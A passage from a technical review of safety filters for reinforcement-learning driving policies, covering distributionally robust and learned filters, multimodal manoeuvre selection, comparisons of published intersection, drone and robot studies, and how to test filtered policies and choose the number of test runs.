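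Chriat and Sun's method has two weaknesses. The disturbance that lowers the return most is not necessarily the most dangerous one, and the filter enforces the barrier condition only on average. If the condition holds on average with no margin and the disturbance is Gaussian, the condition is violated half the time. Chriat and Sun say a chance constraint would fit into the framework, but they did not test one. Their evidence is plotted paths for a simplified car and a quadcopter, and training returns for the car from three random seeds. The trained policies avoided obstacles that a policy ignoring the disturbance hit, but the paper gives no violation rates.

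### Learning the filter as well

A filter can also change while the policy trains. In *Safe Learning MPC with Limited Model Knowledge and Data*, Kandel and Moura (2020) start with large safety margins from a Wasserstein ball and shrink them as the controller collects data about the vehicle. Their controller plans its own actions and has no separate policy.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use a method called Dyna-SAuR to train both a policy and a filter. It first fits several neural networks to recorded data and treats their predictions as unreliable where they disagree. It then trains the filter in this learned model to avoid both failures and unreliable regions. The filter is a network that chooses a half-space of permitted actions in each state, and training rewards it for rejecting as few actions as possible. The policy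 trains with the filter in place and collects new data, which makes the model reliable in more regions and allows a less restrictive filter in the next round.

On a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated walking robot, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the other methods. On the cart, it failed at most once per training run. Its return matched or exceeded those of the other safe methods, but a similar method without a filter consistently had a higher return. On the robot, the return stopped improving early, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to the reliable region expanding slowly.

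These tasks had no other agents. A car's dynamics are much better known than a walking robot's, so learning them would improve a road filter less. The uncertain part is what other drivers will do, and the learned filter has no guarantee that holds across a set of distributions of their behaviour.

### When two manoeuvres are good

The safe action nearest to the policy's proposal can be worse than one further away. Suppose a car on a slip road is level with a car in the lane it needs to join. It could accelerate at 2 m/s² and merge in front, or brake at 2 m/s² and merge behind. The policy gives accelerating a probability of 60% and proposes it. If the filter permits an acceleration of at most 0.5 m/s², it substitutes that value, and the car stays almost alongside the other until the slip road ends. The filter would also have permitted braking at 2 m/s², which would have let the car merge.

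Averaging the two options gives +0.4 m/s², which is no better. Training with the filter running may not solve the problem either. Starting from +0.5 m/s², each small step towards braking at first keeps the car alongside for longer, so a gradient, which measures only the effect of small changes, doesn't lead to the second manoeuvre.

Jun and Joa's filter uses the policy's whole distribution, a Gaussian mixture with one mode for each manoeuvre. It chooses the admissible trajectory with the highest probability density:

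$$\min_{x}\ -\log \sum_m \alpha_m\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_m,\Sigma_m)\quad\text{subject to the safety constraints,}$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the weight of manoeuvre $m$, and $\mu_m$ and $\Sigma_m$ are the mean and covariance of its trajectory. Applied to the acceleration alone, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² in both modes, the density at −2 m/s² is 60 times that at +0.5, so the car brakes. The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. With these values, the filter would abandon the first manoeuvre as soon as it required a correction of more than 0.45 m/s².

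Their parking tests included an open layout and the blocked one, with plans one or two seconds long. The table gives the number of runs out of 50 that reached a goal.

| Filter | Preferred side blocked, 1 s | Preferred side blocked, 2 s | Open, 1 s | Open, 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the most likely route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Filters each route separately and picks one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
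| Uses the whole mixture | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

No filtered run ended in a collision. The first two filters also failed in the open car park with the shorter horizon, so a blocked route explains only part of their poor results. With the longer horizon, following the most likely route gave a slightly higher return in the car park than using the mixture. Solving one problem for all four routes took about 80 ms per step, compared with 237 to 351 ms for filtering them separately.

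The obstacles stood still, and the filter has no guarantee of recursive feasibility. Most RL driving policies also don't output several manoeuvres. Jun and Joa trained a separate policy for each of four goals and combined the policies with a formula based on distance and heading.

### Choosing among the options

A developer should first run the finished policy with the filter in simulation and count how often the filter intervenes. If interventions are rare, adding the filter after training is enough. This is also the practical choice while the risk level and covariance are still changing, or when another company supplies the policy and won't retrain it.

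If the filter intervenes often or the commands chatter, the developer should train with the filter running and penalise the size of each correction. For PPO, the developer should record the action the policy proposed rather than the filtered one, and this also works for other algorithms as long as the filter stays fixed. The penalty weight should start low and rise until interventions become rare. If the car starts waiting at junctions it could safely cross, either the weight is too high or the filter is too cautious, and a larger penalty will only teach the policy the same caution.

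Differentiating through the filter is worth the extra work mainly for deterministic policies and small convex problems, and it still needs a penalty. It does not help when the fallback manoeuvre takes over, because the fallback does not depend on the action the policy proposes, so the derivative is zero.

To reduce the policy's reliance on the filter, a developer can switch the filter off in some of the simulated episodes and penalise collisions there. Proposals of +1.5 and +5 m/s² then have different consequences again. The critic needs an input that shows whether the filter is on, or it will average the returns from the two cases.

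## Testing whether the filtered policy is safer

After training the policy and tuning the filter, a developer still has to test whether the policy drives more safely with the filter than without it. There seems to be no published test of the full system, in which an RL policy drives, a chance constraint must hold for every distribution in a moment-based ambiguity set, and a cone program computes the correction. The evidence comes from systems with only some of these parts.

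### The closest studies

Yu and colleagues (2025) applied a filter to an RL policy at a simulated intersection without traffic lights, and *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended that work. Both filters use a control barrier function that becomes stricter when the outputs of the policy's networks are uncertain, and neither has an ambiguity set.

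*Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (2023) combines an RL policy with chance constraints but assumes Gaussian noise. Safaoui and Summers (2023) built a distributionally robust filter, but it corrects trajectories from an ordinary planner.

| Study | Source of the nominal action | What the filter assumes | Distributionally robust | Test |
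|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone study | RL policy | Gaussian noise | No | 100 simulated runs, plus flights with six drones |
| Safaoui and Summers | Planner that ignores obstacles | Distribution within a Wasserstein ball | Yes | 300 simulated runs in each of three scenes |
| Yu and colleagues | RL policy | Other cars stay put for one step | No | 200 simulated runs of each of three manoeuvres |
| Li and colleagues | RL policy | Other cars hold their velocity | No | Simulated crossings in normal and dense traffic |

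### Collisions and frozen cars at an intersection

In Yu and colleagues' simulation, the car turns left, turns right or goes straight among ten other cars. About five neural networks, called critics, each estimate the distribution of an action's return, and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. After the filter computes a correction, the critics score both the corrected action and the policy's original proposal. The car follows the original proposal if enough critics score it higher. The required share rises with uncertainty and is a little over half at median uncertainty. The critics can therefore override the filter, which a safety filter in the strict sense does not allow.

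The table gives averages over the three manoeuvres, or 600 runs for each version.

| Version | Reached goal | Took over 20 s | Collided | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without filter | 89.5% | 1.2% | 10.5% | 7.8 m/s |
| Filter that the critics can overrule | 93.2% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 7.8 m/s |
| Filter always applied | 73.3% | 27.8% | 2.8% | 6.8 m/s |

The rows add up to more than 100%, so some runs count in two columns. The three versions had 63, 22 and 17 collisions. Chance cannot plausibly explain the drop from 63 to 22, but it easily explains the difference between 22 and 17. Applying the filter at every step therefore greatly reduced progress without measurably improving safety.

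Li and colleagues drop the vote and make the barrier adjustable, relaxing it when the uncertainty is below its 95th percentile and tightening it when the uncertainty is above. A second network corrects errors in the barrier's one-step prediction. They count breaches of traffic rules as violations, as well as collisions.

| Version | Normal: reached goal | Normal: frozen | Normal: violation | Dense: reached goal | Dense: frozen | Dense: violation |
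|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft actor-critic | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 61.3% | 3.3% | 35.3% |
| Risk-averse policy, no filter | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Risk-averse policy, fixed filter | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
| Risk-averse policy, adjustable filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

In normal traffic, training the policy with an ensemble of critics and an emphasis on the worst quarter of outcomes roughly halved the violations. The adjustable filter halved them again. The best of the seven other RL methods compared still had a violation rate of 11.5%.

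The fixed filter had the same violation rate as the adjustable one in normal traffic, but only because its car hardly ever moved. Among runs in which the car did not freeze, a third ended in a violation with the fixed filter, compared with under 5% with the adjustable one.

The fixed filter was a weak baseline, though. It also ran during training, and Li and colleagues explain that a stationary car collects little useful experience. They tuned the barrier's coefficients with a search that, for at least one of their two barrier types, minimised only the violation rate, which favours settings that stop the car. The adjustable filter is looser than the fixed one about 95% of the time, so the comparison should also have included a fixed filter loosened by a constant amount.

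The relaxation also removes the barrier function's guarantee. Uncertainty about the policy's expected return controls the relaxation. This uncertainty doesn't describe the other cars' positions, so it can't replace a covariance in a chance constraint.

### What the drones add

The drone study is the closest match in structure. Six small quadrotors had to cross a 3 m by 3 m area with seven fixed obstacles, all at the same height. The filter had to keep the drones apart. It planned one second ahead and allowed a 1% risk for each pair of drones and each obstacle, divided equally among ten time steps. The position noise had a standard deviation of about 1 cm.

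| Simulated method | Successful runs out of 100 | Median steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| RL policy with filter | 99 | 236 |
| RL policy with filter, no terminal condition | 92 | 325 |
| Planner without RL, no terminal condition | 55 | 150 |

The times cover successful runs only. With the terminal condition, the planner without RL failed in every run because of numerical problems. Failures include solver errors as well as collisions, so the table doesn't give a collision rate. It also has no row for six unfiltered drones.

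In a separate test, a single drone started from 10,000 positions. Under the policy alone, it sometimes hit obstacles or left the area. With the filter, it stayed safe but failed to reach the goal from fewer than 2% of the positions.

In the real flights, the filter also ran on the output of a simple controller that steered each drone straight at its target. The filter kept the drones safe with either controller, but the simple one took several times as long as the learned policy, and one drone typically got stuck between two obstacles.

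Replacing the Gaussian factor with the robust one would make this filter distributionally robust, an option the paper mentions and calls far more conservative. One step ahead, the combined standard deviation of a drone's and an obstacle's position is about 1.7 cm. With a risk of 0.1% per step, the Gaussian margin is 5 cm and the robust margin is 55 cm. The robust margin would close most of the gaps in a 3 m space with seven obstacles.

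### Robustness or a larger margin?

Safaoui and Summers compared three versions of their filter. The first used the mean of the predicted positions, the second used the CVaR of the worst 20% of samples, and the third used the highest such CVaR over a Wasserstein ball with a radius of 5 cm. They tested each version with a round robot and a round obstacle, both 30 cm in radius, in a head-on encounter, an overtaking manoeuvre and a crossing. The filters received samples with Gaussian noise, while the obstacle's real positions had Laplace noise, which has the same mean and covariance but heavier tails.

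In 300 runs of each scene, the robust version had no collisions. The worst overlap between the two bodies was about 45 cm for the version that used the mean and 22 cm for the one that used plain CVaR.

This is weak evidence for the ambiguity set. As an earlier section showed, a Wasserstein ball without bounds on the errors adds a constant margin of $\theta/\varepsilon$ to the CVaR. Here the margin is 5 cm / 0.2 = 25 cm, slightly more than the worst overlap with plain CVaR. The settings also let every CVaR version plan for an average overlap of up to 10 cm in the worst 20% of cases, so the plain version could cause collisions even if it had the right distribution. Requiring an average clearance of 15 cm in those cases would have given the plain version exactly the same constraints as the robust one.

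A test of a robust filter therefore needs at least three baselines.

- The bare policy shows whether the filter helps at all. It should be a policy trained without the filter, because one trained with it may rely on it.
- A Gaussian filter with the same mean and covariance shows what the assumption about shape changes. At equal tightening factors the two filters send identical actions, so the developer has to run both at several risk levels.
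- A filter with a fixed extra margin, equal to the robust filter's average margin, shows whether the covariance is useful.

The robust filter can be safer than a fixed margin of the same average size only if the covariance varies, because otherwise the two filters are identical. In the traffic from the previous sections, the lead car's acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² in steady traffic, which is 90% of the time, and 2.8 m/s² near slip roads. With a factor of 3, the robust margins are 1.5 and 8.4 m/s², which average 2.2 m/s² over time. With a fixed margin of 2.2 m/s², the worst-case violation probability is 5% in steady traffic and 62% near slip roads. With the robust filter, it is 10% in both.

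The results are easiest to compare on a plot of collisions against travel time, with one curve for each filter and one point for each setting. If the robust filter's curve coincides with the fixed-margin filter's, the ambiguity set only determines the size of the margin.

Everything else, including the policy and the fallback, should stay the same, as it did when *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* compared the two versions of gatekeeper.

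### What to measure

A single success rate can't show why a filter failed. The developer should record these six results separately.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Runs with any contact, including from behind, and the impact speed |
| Constraint violations | Share of decisions at the filter's limit for which the inequality later failed, and by how much |
| Interventions | Share of steps with a changed action, and the size of the change |
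| Infeasible steps | Steps with no admissible action, listed separately from solver timeouts |
| Progress | Travel time and frozen runs, over all runs |
| Comfort | Hardest braking and largest jerk |

The filter predicts two seconds ahead but replaces its action after a tenth of a second, so the predicted motion never happens as planned. The developer can still check afterwards whether an action violated the constraint. In the car-following case, the constraint was $u \le 4 + a_o$, where $u$ is the ego car's acceleration and $a_o$ the lead car's. Suppose the lead car started at 22 m/s and covered 40 m in the next two seconds, 4 m less than at constant speed. This corresponds to an acceleration of −2 m/s², so an action of +1 m/s² satisfied the constraint. If the lead car had covered only 37 m, its acceleration would have been −3.5 m/s² and the same action would have violated the constraint.

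This count should include only steps where the limit restricts the car. Suppose those are 2% of all steps, and the constraint fails in 30% of them and never otherwise. The failure rate over the whole drive is then 0.6%, well below a risk level of 10%, but the rate in the steps where the limit restricts the car is three times that level.

Interventions and infeasible steps help explain the other results. Many small interventions suggest that the policy has not adapted to the filter. If collisions follow infeasible steps, the fallback needs work. Collisions after steps the filter approved suggest a problem with the moments, the horizon or the perception system.

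### Traffic unlike the data

Passing a test in the same traffic used to estimate the filter's mean and covariance shows only that the software works. The ambiguity set is supposed to help when the traffic distribution differs from that estimate, so the test has to change the distribution, preferably by a known amount.

One kind of change alters the distribution's shape but keeps its mean and covariance, so the new distribution is still in the set. For example, suppose a lead driver brakes at 1.3 m/s² in 37% of cases and otherwise accelerates at 0.77 m/s². His acceleration has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s², the same values used in the filter. A Gaussian filter with a 10% risk level allows for only 1.28 m/s² of braking, so it fails in 37% of cases if the policy's proposed action always exceeds the filter's limit. The robust filter allows for 3 m/s² and never fails in this example. However,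 each of the Gaussian filter's failures leaves a gap of 9.96 m instead of 10 m, so the developer should also record the size of each violation.

Safaoui and Summers's switch from Gaussian to Laplace noise was a change of this kind. A moment-based filter's guarantee would have covered it.

The other kind of test uses traffic outside the set. The developer can double the standard deviation of the lead car's braking, shift its mean, or add behaviour missing from the recordings, such as cars that cut in. For a wrong mean or variance, the formula in the section on the variance gives the worst-case violation rate, and a higher measured rate means something else is wrong as well. These tests also show how much error the filter tolerates before it becomes unsafe.

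Li and colleagues raised the traffic density from 20 to 30 cars per kilometre and tested only left turns across oncoming traffic. The filter prevented about half of the violations, as it did in normal traffic. The other cars still followed the same driver model, so the test covered denser traffic but not different driver behaviour. In one further run, three crashed cars blocked the intersection. The uncertainty rose, the filter intervened more strongly, and the car crept past. This shows that the mechanism can work, but a single run is not enough to estimate how often it does.

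### How many runs

The calculation that gave 299 recordings for the scenario approach also gives the number of test runs. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the developer needs $n$ independent runs without a failure, where

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad n \ge \frac{3}{p} .$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.05 takes 59 independent runs without a failure, because $0.95^{59}$ is 0.048. For a rate of 0.001, it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Each failure raises the number of runs needed.

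| Failures observed | Runs for a rate below 0.05 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good enough leads to claiming success too often. If the developer changes the filter after a failure, the count restarts at zero, since the earlier runs tested a different filter.

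By this standard, the drones' 99 successes out of 100 support a failure rate below 4.7%. Safaoui and Summers's 300 runs without a collision support a collision rate below 1% in each scene. The robust gatekeeper's 24 safe runs out of 25 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17.6%.

Comparing the filtered policy with human drivers takes far more data. The US average is one police-reported crash in about 18,000 hours of driving. To support a claim that its rate is lower, a filtered car would have to drive 54,000 hours without such a crash. To support the same claim about the US death rate, it would have to drive 250 million miles without a death.

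Showing that one filter is better than another can also take more runs than showing that either is good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the collision rate from 10% to 5%, a developer needs about 430 runs with each filter. Detecting a drop from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 runs with each. Giving both filters the same starting positions and the same random decisions by other drivers reduces these numbers, because most runs then end the same way with both filters and only those that end differently help to compare them.

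All these counts refer to independent runs. A drive of one minute contains 600 decisions but may contain only one difficult encounter, so it should count as one run. Results also vary between training runs. Li and colleagues trained each algorithm three times, and ordinary soft actor-critic's violation rate of 21.1% had a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points. A thousand test runs of one trained policy give a precise result for that policy but not for the training method, so a developer comparing methods has to train several policies with each.

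### What simulation leaves out

The most serious gap is that real drivers often react to the filtered car differently from simulated ones. In both intersection studies, the other cars use a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. They also predict positions two seconds ahead and yield according to the right of way. These simulated drivers are never distracted, don't insist on going first, and wait if the filter stops the car in the middle of the junction.

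Simulated traffic can make hard braking look safer than it is. Suppose the filter brakes the car from 25 m/s to a standstill at 5 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs a gap of at least 27 m to avoid a collision, but many drivers follow one second behind, which is 25 m at this speed. The basic Intelligent Driver Model has no reaction time, so a simulated follower would start to brake at once. The simulation would then count the intervention as a success, although it could cause a rear-end collision on a real road.

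Replaying recorded traffic has the opposite fault, because the recorded cars follow real trajectories but don't react at all. If the filtered car brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the car behind drives into it, even though a real driver might have avoided the collision. Replay is useful for checking the first seconds after a decision, before the filtered car has moved far from the recorded one. For longer runs, the developer needs simulated drivers who react, with delays, inattention and a range of temperaments fitted to real data.

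The filter also changes the distribution it is supposed to guard against. The car in the earlier example follows at 16 m at a risk level of 10% and at 30 m at 1%. Other drivers will cut into a 30 m gap more often, so recordings from a car that follows closely contain too few cut-ins. Lowering the risk level can therefore make the ambiguity set wrong. After every substantial change to the filter, the developer should collect new drives with the filter active and use them to recheck the mean and variance.

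The problem of reactions does not arise in the two older studies. Safaoui and Summers's obstacles follow a preset course, apart from noise. In the drone flights, one computer controls all six drones, and the filter has access to what each will do.

Simulators also tend to leave out perception errors. In both intersection studies, the policy receives the other cars' positions and speeds directly, not through a camera or radar that could miss a car. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter's guarantee covers a single step, ignores changes in the other cars' states, and can fail because of limits on braking and steering.

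A sensible next step after simulation is to run the filter on a real car while a human drives, without connecting it to the actuators. Engineers can use the log to measure how often the filter would have intervened and how often it would have found no admissible action, and to check whether its predictions were right. Seeing how other drivers react to the interventions requires letting the filter control the car, first on a closed track with hired drivers following behind, and then on public roads with a safety driver who can take over.
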